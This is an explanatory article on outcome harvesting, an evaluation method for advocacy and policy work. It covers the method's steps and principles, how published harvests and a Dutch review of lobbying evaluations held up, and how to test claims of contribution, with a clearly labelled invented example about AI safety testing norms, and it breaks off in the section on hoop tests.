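# Outcome harvesting to document changes in AI safety norms, practices and policy

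## What outcome harvesting is and how it works

Outcome harvesting is a method for evaluating work whose results are hard to predict, such as advocacy, policy research and network building. Evaluators start with evidence of what people and organisations have begun to do differently, rather than with the project's targets, and work backward to find out whether and how the project helped. They then check the answer with independent people who know the events. The evaluator Ricardo Wilson-Grau and fifteen colleagues began developing the method around 2004. Oxfam, the Ford Foundation and the World Bank have used it.

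*Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012), a guide published by the Ford Foundation's Middle East and North Africa office, defines the method's main terms. An outcome is a change in the behaviour, relationships, activities, policies or practices of a person, group or institution, which the guide calls the social actor. The change agent is whoever helped to bring the change about, usually the organisation that runs the project. The harvester manages the evaluation, from inside or outside that organisation, and the harvest user is the person or body that will use the findings to make a decision, such as a foundation choosing which grants to renew. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting*, a later entry in an online library of evaluation methods, defines a change agent more narrowly, as someone outside the project whom the project influences and who then influences others. Under the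 2012 definition, a think tank that persuades a regulator is itself the change agent.

### Why start from the change

Most funders plan a project around objectives and indicators, often in a table known as a logical framework, or logframe. At the end, an evaluator compares the results with the plan. This works well for a vaccination programme, where the staff know in advance what they will deliver and roughly what it will do, but badly for advocacy. An advocacy group can publish a paper and brief a minister, but it cannot make the minister act, and it often cannot foresee which minister, company or court will respond. If a group campaigns for a law and loses the vote, it scores nothing on the indicator "law passed", even if three companies then adopt the rule voluntarily.

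Wilson-Grau recalled meeting this problem in more than forty projects and organisations, whose managers had revised their plans so often that checking results against the originals made no sense. Michael Quinn Patton, a fellow evaluator, reproduced the passage after Wilson-Grau's death. Goele Scheers, another of the method's developers, describes the same frustration among staff. In a webinar recorded in *Outcome Harvesting & the Emerging Intersections with AI*, Scheers (2026) said that staff know change is happening, but it does not fit the indicators, it was never in the logframe, and other people helped to cause it.

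Outcome harvesting draws on two older approaches. Its definition of an outcome as a change in what somebody does comes from Outcome Mapping, which Canada's International Development Research Centre set out in a 2001 handbook. Users of Outcome Mapping begin at the planning stage by deciding whom they hope to influence. Outcome harvesting needs no such plan, and INTRAC's *Outcome Harvesting* (2017), a short paper from a British nonprofit that trains charities in evaluation, names this as the main difference between the two methods. An evaluator can therefore use outcome harvesting where there was never a plan or where events have made the plan out of date. The second source is Patton's utilisation-focused evaluation, in which the evaluator designs the whole study around what particular people intend to do with it.

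### What counts as an outcome

An output is something the change agent produces and controls, such as a report, course or meeting. An outcome is something a social actor does differently. Impact is the further effect on people's lives or the environment. The World Bank's *Outcome-Based Learning Field Guide* (2014), written after pilots on about twenty of the bank's projects, places outcomes in a programme's "sphere of influence", where the programme can affect events but not control them.

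Stopping at outcomes keeps a harvester's findings checkable but leaves out impact. For example, a harvester can establish that a company adopted a testing rule, but would need other evidence to determine whether the rule has made anyone safer.

Wilson-Grau and Britt count greater awareness, knowledge or commitment as an outcome only if conduct also changes. A legislator's remark that a briefing was eye-opening would not count unless the legislator also did something, such as table an amendment. BetterEvaluation is less strict and accepts verifiable changes in attitude and belief. Both count setbacks and unintended effects as outcomes. They also count inaction, such as when a ministry drops a harmful plan, though Wilson-Grau and Britt concede that people find it awkward to describe something that did not happen as a change.

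The harvester writes a description of each outcome, stating at least who changed what, when and where, and how the change agent contributed. Most harvesters also explain why the change matters, and some add its history, the part that others played, or conflicting views of the event. Wilson-Grau and Britt ask for enough detail that a reader with no knowledge of the subject can follow the description, and for facts that would be the same whoever collected them. The change must have happened during the period being evaluated, but the contribution may have come months or years earlier.

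Scheers gives a real example from Mongolia. In July 2018 the labour ministry brought thirteen disabled people's organisations into the drafting of a chapter of the employment law. According to the significance statement, the ministry had previously had no dialogue with them. According to the contribution statement, the organisations submitted a paper in May, and a partner of the project met the ministry three times in June to press for a working group. The partner then gave the group technical and logistical help.

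People used to reporting on their own activities find this hard to write. The following example is invented, including both organisations. The Harbour Testing Institute, a nonprofit, wants AI companies to let outsiders test their models before release, and its staff first offer the harvester this:

> In 2025 the Harbour Testing Institute held four workshops on outside testing for staff of AI companies.

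That is an output. The institute acted, and no company did anything differently as a result. The staff try again:

> The institute raised awareness of outside testing across the AI industry.

Now there is a supposed change, but no identifiable social actor, no date and no act that anyone could check. After several rounds of questions they arrive at a usable description:

> *Outcome.* In March 2026 Northmere AI, a model developer in Toronto, adopted a written rule that an outside team must test each new model for two weeks before release. It first applied the rule in May 2026.
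>
> *Significance.* Before adopting the rule, Northmere had used only its own staff for such tests and had made no public commitment about them.
>
> *Contribution.* In October 2025 the institute published a model testing agreement. Two of its researchers met Northmere's head of safety three times between November 2025 and January 2026. Northmere's rule repeats four clauses of the agreement almost word for word.
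>
> *Others who contributed.* A bank that buys Northmere's models asked for outside testing in December 2025.

Anyone can read the published rule and compare the clauses, but only the people present know what happened in the meetings. The bank is a rival explanation, meaning another cause that could account for the same change. Northmere may have been going to adopt some rule anyway to keep its customer, and only borrowed the institute's wording. An honest description names the bank so that an independent informant can comment on how much it mattered.

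### The six steps

The harvester and the harvest users begin by designing the harvest. They choose a few questions whose answers the users can act on, and agree what each outcome description must contain, where the information will come from and how to classify it later. In one of Wilson-Grau and Britt's examples, the user is a donor's management team that, after eight years of grantmaking, wants to know what its grantees have together done to make global governance more democratic and what that implies for its strategy. The users can revise the design as findings come in.

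In the second step, the harvester reads existing documents, including progress reports, earlier evaluations and press releases, and drafts outcome descriptions with questions attached. Wilson-Grau and Britt reproduce one such draft, about how the Rita Fund, which raises money for women's funds around the world, was created in the United States. A women's rights organisation had claimed that its 2008 report inspired the fund. In the margin, the harvester asks who created the fund, when and exactly where, and whether the organisation did anything more active than publish a report.

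In the third step, the harvester sends those queries to the change agents, who correct the drafts and add outcomes that nobody had written down. The text may pass back and forth several times. People seldom volunteer their failures, so the harvester asks directly about negative and unintended outcomes. Wilson-Grau and Britt tell harvesters to warn informants that a list of only successes suggests either that the claims are not credible or that the organisation is taking too few risks. Some informants need confidentiality, for example because a public account of how they persuaded an official would end the relationship. The harvester can then publish a reduced version, but every description, public or private, must be one that an outsider could in principle check. The step ends with an agreed set of descriptions for which the informants are accountable on the record. Scheers now teaches the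 second and third steps as one, which is why some recent courses list five steps.

The fourth step is substantiation, in which the harvester takes the finished descriptions to substantiators, people who know about the change and are independent of the change agent. Wilson-Grau and Britt reproduce a form from a case in which Iran released a women's rights defender after five months in prison. AWID, an international women's association, had coordinated the groups working for the release. On the form, substantiators mark whether they agree fully, agree in part or disagree with the description of Iran's decision, and separately with the account of how AWID influenced it. They can add comments on each. The separation matters because a substantiator may be certain that the prisoner was released but doubt that AWID contributed much.

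Few harvests have the resources to check every outcome. In the draft *Outcome Harvesting Substantiation Decision-Making Tool*, Carmen Wilson-Grau, Lauren Serpe and colleagues (2025) suggest choosing which outcomes to check according to the purpose. An organisation that wants to understand its own influence better should check outcomes where it doubts its contribution, while one that must account to a donor should check those where somebody disputes the facts. They advise contacting two or three substantiators per outcome, since only one or two are likely to reply. If nobody suitable can be found, the outcome stays unsubstantiated and has to be listed among the study's limitations in the final write-up.

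The choice of substantiators is a weak point, because the change agent often knows best who was involved and so supplies the names. In a Cambodian harvest described by Carmen Wilson-Grau and colleagues, each partner organisation had to name two or three people for its outcomes, and the evaluators picked one at random. This limits hand-picking but doesn't eliminate it. The people named were also beneficiaries of the programme, who may hesitate to contradict an organisation they depend on. Wilson-Grau and colleagues caution against this imbalance of power.

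In the fifth step, analysis, the harvester sorts the descriptions and looks for patterns. A simple table is enough for a dozen outcomes. Three evaluators who harvested 653 outcomes from 61 grantees of a United Nations fund to end violence against women needed a database with about three dozen variables. Wilson-Grau and Britt illustrate the purpose of this step with seventeen outcomes on women's inheritance rights in one African country. The harvester arranged them by year and divided them into changes of policy, changes of practice, and smaller changes that led to either. Readers could then see an order of events that was not in any single description.

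Last, the harvester helps the users apply the findings. Wilson-Grau and Britt advise harvesters to propose points for discussion and make few recommendations, because users must also weigh money, politics and confidential matters that the harvester does not know about. INTRAC is slightly less strict and lets harvesters suggest courses of action. One harvest shows why restraint matters. An organisation had asked whether its spending was cost-effective, and the harvester counted the outcomes for each programme. Few appeared under gender equity, because the organisation had designed that programme to support all the others and the harvester had listed each outcome only under its principal programme. A reader who relied on the count alone might have cut the wrong budget. The harvester proposed that the organisation discuss the question internally and did not offer a verdict.

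### The nine principles

Wilson-Grau wrote on the American Evaluation Association's blog that in over fifty evaluations he had never applied the method the same way twice. But he also reported coming across as many misuses of the method as creative advances, so he set down the principles underlying its steps. He held that an evaluator may modify or even skip a step as long as they still follow the principles.

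BetterEvaluation lists nine of them. Five concern the process:

- keep the harvest useful to its users throughout;
- involve the right people to the right degree;
- coach informants to formulate their own outcome statements;
- prefer a few useful outcomes to a long list;
- learn the method by practising it.

The other four concern content: harvesting social change, stating each outcome as an observable or otherwise verifiable change, establishing that the intervention plausibly influenced it, and making sure the outcomes are credible enough.

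The harvest's standard of proof depends on what counts as "credible enough". Wilson-Grau and Britt regard credibility as relative. It depends on how far the users trust the data, the process and the harvester, and on what they plan to do with the result. A team that wants to improve next year's work may accept its own staff's word, but a government about to renew a large grant should not. Wilson-Grau therefore concluded that substantiation is unnecessary where the original data are credible enough for their intended use.

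The principle is sensible for internal learning but risky for publicity, because the harvest users who decide when the evidence suffices are often funders or managers who would like the project to have succeeded. Outsiders reading the published findings may need a higher standard. Outcomes from two harvests are also not comparable until one knows how thoroughly each harvester checked them. Carmen Wilson-Grau and colleagues are stricter than the founder was. They require substantiation in any evaluation, though not after each round of internal monitoring, and say that confidence in the results should be high whoever the audience is.

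### Contribution and attribution

Contribution means that the change agent was one of the causes of a change. Attribution is the part of the change that would not have happened without the agent. Attributing an outcome requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, usually by comparison with similar cases that the project did not affect. Harvesters rarely have a comparable labour ministry or parliament that the project did not affect, so they claim only contribution. Wilson-Grau and Britt list the pursuit of attribution among the common mistakes of harvesting. They point out that a change agent's influence may be partial, indirect or accidental, and that others are usually working toward the same end.

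Organisations that commission harvests mostly respect this limit. The research firm Causal Map read the nine questions that three published harvests were meant to answer. The harvests were for Oxfam Novib, ActionAid Denmark and NIMD, a Dutch institute that supports political parties. None of the questions asked what share of the change was due to the programme.

The harvester still has to show contribution, and Wilson-Grau and Britt are inconsistent about how strong the proof must be. In one passage the harvester must establish it "beyond a reasonable doubt", from validated reports, direct observation and simple inference. Elsewhere the harvester must establish a plausible relationship of cause and effect, which is a much lower standard. If a campaign group met a company in January and the company changed its policy in March, influence is plausible. It remains plausible even if the company's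 board had already made the decision in December and the group never learned of it. Because a plausibility test rules out absurd claims but not many false ones, the method relies heavily on substantiators who saw the decision from another perspective.

### When the guides advise against it

BetterEvaluation does not recommend outcome harvesting for projects that rest on strong existing evidence or that closely follow their theory of change (the planned chain from activities to results). When staff know what should happen, it is simpler to check whether it did. Wilson-Grau and Britt add that the method suits users who want to learn about achievements rather than whether a team carried out its activities. According to INTRAC, it is also a poor fit for an agency that wants to know how far it met a specific objective. The method includes no guidance for investigating one large planned change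 in depth. An organisation that has spent five years on a single bill would learn more from a close study of how that bill passed.

Outcome harvesting has limits even where it fits. A harvester finds only changes that somebody recorded or remembers, so INTRAC expects a bias toward changes that are easy to notice. Informants have to give a good deal of time, and more for older events. According to Wilson-Grau and Britt, a harvest cannot be done properly without the people who tried to bring about the change.

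### AI safety and the missing harvest

Outcome harvesting was designed for conditions like those in work on AI safety norms. Researchers, campaigners, officials and company staff all try to influence the same few companies and legislatures, and few of them could have predicted in 2020 which of their ideas would end up in a company policy or a statute. Yet web searches in late 2026 found no published outcome harvest devoted to AI safety. An organisation may have run one and kept it private because lobbying is sensitive.

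The closest published work uses methods other than outcome harvesting. Caribou Digital (2022) evaluated an initiative on the ethics and governance of AI that had granted about $23 million to 39 organisations. It reviewed more than 200 documents, surveyed grantees and held 30 interviews, but judged the results against a theory of change it had reconstructed from the initiative's work. The European AI & Society Fund (2023) summarised what its grantees reported about their own progress, including their advocacy on the European Union's AI Act, under the fund's existing objectives and indicators. Both organised their evidence around what a programme meant to do. *Getting started with impact evaluation surveys*, written by a consultant, reports that a 2023 survey assessed the impact of AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people enter the field.

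Some harvests have covered subjects closer to AI safety. Sabarre, Bruno-van Vijfeijken and colleagues (2021), in *TAI Evaluation of Beneficial Ownership Policy Outcomes*, describe a harvest of policy changes on disclosing who really owns companies, another technical field in which advocates press governments for new rules. AI itself appears in the harvesting literature mostly as a tool. Scheers proposes using language models to sort documents and spot gaps in draft descriptions, and Powell and Rassmann, in *From Interviews to Action*, report on an evaluation in which an AI interviewer questioned the informants.

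The five AI cases that follow are therefore reconstructions from public documents, without the interviews that a real harvest needs. The lack of interviews matters more for claims about who contributed to a change than for claims that the change happened. Carmen Wilson-Grau and colleagues accept documents as a check on whether a change happened, and a company's published policy or the text of a law is good evidence of that kind. But they warn that documents often contain too little about contribution, and they reserve "substantiation" for a check that includes independent people. Scheers defines the term more broadly, to include documents, but also wants independent informants for the link between a contribution and a change. By either definition, a claim that some group influenced a company or a legislature stays unsubstantiated in these cases unless an independent person who knew of the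 decision has described it in public.

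## How published harvests have held up

According to *OH Evaluation Reports*, on the Outcome Harvesting website, many organisations keep their harvests confidential, so the public record is only a selection. Three of the public harvests are for Oxfam Novib (the Dutch branch of Oxfam), the Netherlands Institute for Multiparty Democracy (NIMD) and ActionAid Denmark. Wilson-Grau or Scheers worked on each of the three, so these harvests show the method as used by people who helped to design it.

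Most of the figures for Oxfam Novib and ActionAid are second-hand and need some care. They come from Causal Map, which read both reports while working out which parts of a harvest could be automated. Causal Map labels its page a work in progress, and at least one total on it is wrong. It counts nine evaluation questions across the three harvests, but gives four for Oxfam Novib, three for NIMD and six for ActionAid, which add up to 13.

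### Three harvests

Oxfam Novib's Global Programme spent €22 million between 2005 and 2008 on 38 organisations that worked on livelihoods and political participation. In an evaluation published in 2010, Wilson-Grau, Juliette Majot and Wolfgang Richert examined how far the grantees had achieved outcomes and contributed to changes in policy and practice, whether the programme had responded well to a changing world, whether the grantees had added value to Oxfam's own campaigns, and how the programme had contributed to the grantees' achievements. The programme's contribution to change was less direct than the grantees' own, because Oxfam Novib could influence a ministry only through a grantee.

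The evaluators asked for up to ten of each grantee's most significant outcomes. They agreed on the wording of each outcome's description with the grantee, usually over two or three rounds of correspondence. The final set contained more than 300 outcomes from 111 countries.

*Outcome Harvesting Mid-Term Evaluation of NIMD Country Programmes* (Scheers and Wilson-Grau, 2018) covers programmes in Colombia, Mali, Mozambique and Tunisia. NIMD wanted to know whether the outcomes formed a pattern of progress towards its objectives, how well they matched its theory of change for each country, and whether outcome harvesting suited its work. The evaluators held a two-day workshop with the local partner in each country and gathered 90 outcomes. The harvest was supposed to cover January 2016 to April 2018, but the partner in Mozambique argued at its workshop for including earlier changes that had led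 to later ones. The evaluators counted 12 of the 90 outcomes as falling outside the period.

ActionAid Denmark's tax justice programme aimed to improve public services for people in poverty and make taxation redistribute resources more fairly. Scheers, who evaluated it, had six questions and warned that an outcome evaluation might not answer one of them. At the end of the harvesting workshop, participants reviewed the collected outcomes, named kinds of change that seemed missing or underrepresented, and added outcomes of those kinds during the following week. Causal Map does not give the total number of outcomes.

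Harvesting takes time, much of it from people who aren't paid to evaluate. Oxfam Novib's evaluators budgeted an average of 11.5 hours for each grantee, or about 440 hours for all 38. Some grantees spent two to four times as long as the evaluators did, which would be 23 to 46 hours each if the evaluators kept to that average. In the NIMD harvest, Scheers and Wilson-Grau judged a two-day workshop about right, because a shorter one would have missed outcomes and a longer one would have exhausted people. The Tunisian partner, whose staff were involved for the whole week, still found the method time-intensive. The evaluators thought half a day might be enough once an organisation harvested regularly.

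### What the checks found

Oxfam Novib's evaluators tried to substantiate 112 outcomes, and 95 independent people replied. Causal Map gives these results:

| Result | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Fully confirmed | 30 |
| Partly confirmed | 21 |
| Mixed | 12 |
| Disputed | 3 |
| No informant reached | 46 |
| **Total** | **112** |

The categories add up, but it is less clear how the evaluators chose their sample. Causal Map writes that they checked every second outcome, yet 112 is closer to a third of the 300 or more they collected.

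Informants disputed only three of the 66 outcomes on which anyone replied. One explanation is that the descriptions were accurate. The evaluators had questioned the grantee about each description two or three times before an informant saw it, and claims that did not hold up had probably been dropped or toned down. Informants also fully confirmed fewer than half of the 66, so they were not simply approving whatever they received.

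The other explanation is that informants rarely object when the claimant has chosen them. Grantees nominated the people who checked their accounts, as partners did in the Cambodian harvest. Some informants may also have disagreed without saying so. An official who thinks a campaign group is exaggerating may ignore the email rather than contradict the group in writing, and 46 outcomes received no reply.

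Causal Map points out that the two explanations would be easier to tell apart if the rate of disagreement could be compared with the rate among informants nominated by someone other than the claimant. The Oxfam Novib data do not include that second rate, so three disputes in 66 is a poor estimate of how often the grantees were wrong.

The NIMD harvest had fewer informants but separated the change from the contribution:

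| Country | Outcomes harvested | Selected for checking | Substantiated | Informants | Contribution confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 25 | 13 | 12 | 3 | Not fully |
| Mali | 15 | 15 | 15 | 4 | Not fully |
| Mozambique | 24 | 13 | 13 | 3 | Not fully |
| Tunisia | 26 | 12 | 12 | 10 | Yes |

Informants confirmed the descriptions of what had changed in all four countries, but fully confirmed NIMD's contribution only in Tunisia. Scheers and Wilson-Grau attribute this to the politics of the work. NIMD depends on the trust of rival politicians, and asking an outsider whether NIMD had influenced one of them could damage that trust. In Mozambique the evaluators could not ask about contribution, but they checked some contribution statements against documents. A group that advises AI companies in private would face the same difficulty.

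The timetable made matters worse. To avoid a second trip, the evaluators interviewed informants in the day or two after each workshop. Partners therefore had to propose informants before they knew which outcomes they would claim, and the evaluators had only the evenings to prepare, which was too little time to write detailed questions about particular outcomes. The evaluators had also meant to let NIMD's staff decide whether the evidence was credible enough, as the method requires. But the partners sent their last details too late for that discussion, so the evaluators decided themselves.

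### Putting a percentage on contribution

The ActionAid harvest came close to the attribution that Wilson-Grau and Britt warn against. According to Causal Map, change agents rated their own contribution to each outcome as a percentage. Most ratings were above 60 per cent, including nineteen at 80 and three at 90. Scheers lowered some ratings where the documents offered little support. Substantiators then gave their own percentages for eighteen outcomes, and only three were lower than the change agent's. The largest gap was between 90 and 50.

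Agreement of this kind can make the numbers look more solid than they are. Nobody compared the outcomes with what would have happened without ActionAid's partners, so "80 per cent" records how important someone felt a contribution was. The ratings also did not have to be consistent with anyone else's. If three campaign groups had each claimed 80 per cent of the same tax reform, the total would have exceeded 100 per cent, but a harvest that interviewed only one of them would not have revealed this. Causal Map adds that an interested party gave the initial rating and had also nominated the person who approved it.

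NIMD's partners rated themselves just as generously, though in words instead of percentages. They called their contributions "great" and the outcomes "highly significant". Scheers and Wilson-Grau remark that such high ratings are not a general trend in harvests. They advised NIMD to replace its five-point scale with a four-point one so that nobody could choose the middle rating, but this would do little to bring down the high ratings.

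### What the evaluators refused to conclude

In each of the three harvests, the evaluators turned down something a client might have wanted. Oxfam Novib's terms of reference included a sub-question that implied comparing planned and actual outcomes. Both sides had agreed not to make that comparison, so the evaluators called the wording misleading and rewrote it. Scheers strictly followed Wilson-Grau and Britt's advice and gave ActionAid points for discussion but no recommendations.

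For NIMD, Scheers and Wilson-Grau concluded that all four programmes had made progress towards their objectives, but declined to say how significant the achievements were. They had assessed whether the outcomes matched the objectives, not whether the objectives were worth achieving. In their table, a third of Mali's outcomes were unexpected, compared with an eighth of Mozambique's. They suggested that the Malian programme might be taking bolder risks, but added that unexpected outcomes could equally result from poor planning.

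Oxfam Novib's evaluators also warned against comparing numbers of outcomes, because their list was not exhaustive. Causal Map calls this the denominator problem. Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, but a harvest records only the successes. An organisation that reports ten outcomes may have tried to influence twelve institutions or two hundred. The size of a harvest may also depend mostly on its instructions. Ten outcomes from each of 38 grantees would have made 380, so a total of over 300 shows that most grantees nearly filled their quota.

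Memory and pride also affect which outcomes are listed. Scheers noted that most of ActionAid's outcomes were recent and that an organisation's first harvest tends to favour big changes. Participants rated only 6 per cent of ActionAid's outcomes as minor.

The number of outcomes in a harvest can change several times over depending on how an outcome is defined. In an evaluation of a global network of disaster-reduction groups, listed on the Outcome Harvesting website, Kornelia Rassmann and Richard Smith collected 180 changes that members believed had happened. These were too vague to count as outcomes under the method's definition. Only 21 outcomes met it, and the evaluators developed six themes from them into longer stories for independent people to check.

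### The Dutch review

A handful of harvests by its developers cannot show how well the method works in ordinary use. The best evidence on that comes from the Dutch foreign ministry, which spent about €1.16 billion between 2016 and 2020 on programmes that helped civil society groups lobby and campaign. The ministry's evaluation office, IOB, commissioned the Global Development Network, a research organisation, to review which ways of evaluating such work were sound. IOB's *Effectiveness support to lobby and advocacy* (2023) states that the opinions in it are the authors' own.

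*The effectiveness of support to lobby and advocacy* (Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2023) examined the final evaluations of 32 programmes. Twenty-five belonged to Dialogue and Dissent, a fund for lobbying and advocacy, and seven to a fund for sexual and reproductive health and rights. One programme had four evaluations and another had two, so the reviewers read 36 reports. They coded each report against 65 questions about its design, conduct and reporting, and two people independently coded a fifth of the reports. The programmes and their evaluators then had at least 20 working days to challenge the coding. The reviewers did no fieldwork, so they could judge how well each evaluator had supported a claim but not whether the claim was true.

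Outcome harvesting was the most common method, used in 19 of the 36 evaluations. Nine used it alone and ten combined it with another method, most often contribution analysis, in which the evaluator tests a programme's theory of change against evidence and other possible causes. In six evaluations, the reviewers could not tell what method the evaluators had used to link the programme to its results.

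The reviewers rated how much confidence a reader could place in each evaluation's causal claims. A medium rating required clearly defined outcomes and questions, a description of who was interviewed, several separate sources and a plausible account of how the programme's activities led to the outcomes. A high rating also required, among other things, a timeline with the cause before the effect, sources from outside the programme and an attempt to rule out other explanations. Two evaluations earned a high rating, 19 a medium one and 15 a low one. These ratings cover all the evaluations, only 19 of which used outcome harvesting, so they do not show that harvests are worse than the alternatives.

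#### Too many successes

The 36 evaluations contained 1,143 outcomes. *What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations* (Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2025), a later journal version of the review, gives the breakdown. In the lobbying fund, 89 per cent of outcomes were positive, 9 per cent showed no change and 2 per cent were negative. In the health fund, 80 per cent were positive, 11 per cent showed no change and 8 per cent were negative.

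The reviewers do not believe that advocacy succeeds so often. They cite Teles and Schmitt, who in 2011 compared advocacy to venture capital, in which most investments fail and a few pay for the rest. If that is right, the evaluators must have missed many failures. Positive outcomes were just as common for policy, so the doubt remains even if the comparison applies to changing a law and not to easier steps such as training staff or forming a coalition. In the evaluations with medium or high ratings, 299 of the 318 outcomes on engaging with, changing or carrying out policy were positive.

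Health outcomes looked very different, with only six of the 17 from medium-rated evaluations positive, eight showing no change and three negative. Several evaluators in the health fund measured such outcomes against a comparison group. A planned measurement gives a result even when nothing has improved, whereas a failed attempt to persuade a minister leaves no new behaviour for a harvester to describe. The method of measurement may explain only part of the gap, because a programme also has less control over health than over a meeting with an official.

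#### Too little about contribution

The evaluators left the programme's contribution unclear for 69 per cent of outcomes in the lobbying fund and 82 per cent in the health fund. This is a serious gap, because the reader learns that something changed but not what the programme had to do with it. Where the evaluators did rate the contribution, they nearly always called it medium or strong.

Sharma Waddington and colleagues call a related fault "missing beginnings". Many evaluators reported what local groups had achieved but said little about what the programme had done for them, or when. If a group with ten years of lobbying experience joins a programme and then wins a policy change, the programme may have strengthened the group or may only have picked a strong one. Nobody can tell which without a record of the training or money the programme provided and of the group's abilities beforehand.

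Evaluators also seldom tested rival explanations. In 2023 the reviewers wrote that no evaluator working with a small number of cases had tried to rule them out. In 2025 they wrote instead that most had not, which is more consistent with the high rating they gave two such evaluations. In one evaluation that used only outcome harvesting, the evaluators followed and reported every step, including substantiation, and analysed the results carefully, but they had no procedure for considering what else might have caused the changes.

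Some of the low scores reflect poor write-ups. The reviewers gave no marks when they could not tell what an evaluator had done, and several evaluators replied that they had dealt with bias but had not mentioned it in the report. The reviewers also applied criteria that IOB had updated after the evaluators designed their work, so they do not treat their scores as a verdict on the evaluators' performance. But a funder who has only the final report cannot give credit for unreported checks either.

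### The people nobody interviewed

The evaluators did best at comparing several sources, for which they scored 71 per cent of the available marks. For dealing with bias, they scored only 17 per cent in the lobbying fund and 14 per cent in the health fund. The scores differ because the sources were often close to the programme. Ten staff, partners and participants may give matching accounts in interviews because they share the same view of events.

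Sharma Waddington and colleagues call the resulting error omitted-informant bias. The missing people are those who took no part in the programme but know enough to give a different account, such as politicians, journalists, trade unionists and religious leaders. Only three of the 36 evaluations included a map of everyone with a stake in the issue, which would have let readers see who was missing. Interviewers often made things worse by asking about the programme before asking what had changed and why, since informants who have just discussed a programme are likely to think of it when asked for causes.

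The reviewers illustrate the danger with the Philippine "sin tax", a rise in the duty on alcohol and tobacco, though the example does not come from an outcome harvest. In 2015 Kaiser and colleagues evaluated the World Bank's assistance to the country. They concluded that the bank had been instrumental in getting the government to enact the tax, and mentioned nobody else's involvement. In the same year Madore, Rosenberg and Weintraub published a case study at Harvard in which the government itself led the reform. President Aquino and the health minister, a surgeon who favoured prevention, wanted the money to subsidise health insurance. The government and the Asia Foundation, a nonprofit, also commissioned several studies of the tax. The case study barely mentioned the World Bank outside a list of supportive partners.

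The reviewers compare such a reform to pushing a car. One person cannot move it, two do better, and three can move it fairly easily. A fourth is unnecessary and may get in the way. The reviewers judge that the bank was the fifth or sixth person pushing. An evaluator who interviewed only the bank would hear, truthfully, that it had supported the reform and that the reform had happened, but would not learn whether its help was needed.

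The reviewers did not investigate the tax themselves, and how often a case study mentions the bank is weak evidence of the bank's influence. Advisers often work out of sight, so a study centred on the government could have missed them. But the two accounts differ so much that someone who read only one would be badly misinformed about who brought about the tax. A harvester who had spoken to the health ministry as well as the bank would at least have discovered the disagreement.

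### What practitioners reply

Some of the evaluators replied that they had aimed to learn from good and bad practice, not to prove what caused what. Sharma Waddington and colleagues accept that most of the evaluations had several purposes, and they rate only the causal claims. They also see advantages in outcome harvesting. Many of the programmes had made it part of their routine monitoring, and it helps staff and partners feel that the evaluation is theirs.

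NIMD's staff and partners were positive too. Scheers and Wilson-Grau report a consensus that harvesting was better than the institute's existing tools at identifying results and learning from what worked. Partners quickly understood what an outcome was and liked being coached to write their own. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because people gave these opinions soon after the pilot, before anyone could know whether the findings would change a decision. NIMD had also asked the method's founder and one of his closest collaborators to judge whether the method was suitable.

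GSDRC's *The effectiveness of measuring influence*, a summary of research for Britain's Department for International Development, reports a different defence from some experts, who say the tools are sound but people use them badly. Misuse probably explains many of the low scores in the Dutch review, where evaluators skipped steps or failed to describe them, but it does not explain the harvest whose evaluators completed every step and still did not examine other causes.

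The appeal to learning also has a weakness, because an organisation needs to examine its failures to learn. GSDRC found that organisations with a way of measuring their influence tend to concentrate on success stories. Suppose a group met privately with officials before each of its five successes. It may conclude that private meetings work, unless it also knows that it held similar meetings before twenty campaigns that failed.

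One evaluation in the Dutch review recorded an instructive failure. The Dutch development organisation Hivos and the research institute IIED had worked with local groups on energy policy, but attempts to change harmful fossil fuel subsidies had not succeeded. The evaluators gave several reasons, including political changes, new fossil fuel discoveries and a choice within the programme's control. The groups had chosen to work cooperatively with others, which made it harder for them to criticise fossil fuel companies in public.

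## How to test a claimed contribution

Evaluators disagree about whether outcome harvesting deals with causes. The open textbook *Foundations of Evaluation for Planetary Health* (2026) states that the method "doesn't try to assess causality", but the same chapter reprints Wilson-Grau's six steps, in which the harvester records how the intervention "plausibly influenced" each change and makes every statement precise enough to verify.

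Saying that a briefing influenced a ministry means that the briefing was one of the causes of what the ministry did, so a harvest makes causal claims, often hundreds of them. The textbook is right in a narrower sense. Under the six steps, the harvester asks an independent person whether a claim is true, but the steps include no procedure for working out what else could have caused the change, or how much weight a document or an interview deserves. Most evaluators in the Dutch review did not add their own. Two other methods, process tracing and contribution analysis, offer ways to fill this gap.

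### Process tracing and contribution analysis

In process tracing, an investigator reconstructs the steps by which a supposed cause led to an effect and works out what evidence each step would have left. The method works on a single case, with no comparison group. Political scientists used it for decades before evaluators did, as *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* notes. A scholar studying why a government went to war cannot observe what would have happened without the suspected cause, but can look for minutes, letters and drafts that would exist only if that cause had played a part.

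Contribution analysis originated in the field of evaluation, where John Mayne set it out in a 1999 discussion paper for Canada's auditor general. The evaluator writes down how the programme was supposed to lead to the change, gathers evidence on each causal link and on other possible causes, and drafts an account of the programme's contribution. The evaluator then looks for points a sceptic would challenge, collects more evidence on them and revises the account.

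Contribution analysis gives the evaluator a whole argument to defend, but it does not show how much one piece of evidence should change anyone's opinion. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, criticised existing approaches based on a programme's theory of change for this. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014), Befani and Mayne combined process tracing with contribution analysis and judged the combination better than either method alone. They used a hypothetical teaching programme meant to improve girls' school results, which illustrates the procedure but does not test it.

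Neither method measures the size of an effect. Process tracing can explain how and why a cause produced a result, but IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* states that it cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. Process tracing can strengthen a claim of contribution but cannot turn it into a claim of attribution.

The first step is to make the claim specific enough to test. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, a guide written for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies, warns that "the intervention had an influence" is too vague, because almost any programme has influenced somebody. One of her cases began with a claim almost as vague, that IIED's toolkit for analysing cities in crisis had influenced the municipality of Greater Amman, in Jordan. After several rounds of interviews, the evaluators had a chain of specific claims: researchers at an aid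 organisation had used a draft of the toolkit to write interview questions, used those questions in a study, and turned the study into a brief of recommendations, and the municipality had then put those recommendations into its resilience strategy. Each link would have left different evidence, so the evaluators could check each one separately.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if the claim is true. A claim that fails the test is false, but passing proves little because many false claims would also pass. BetterEvaluation gives timing as an example, since a cause has to come before its effect. If a company adopted a rule in March, a paper that nobody outside the research group saw until April cannot have shaped it.

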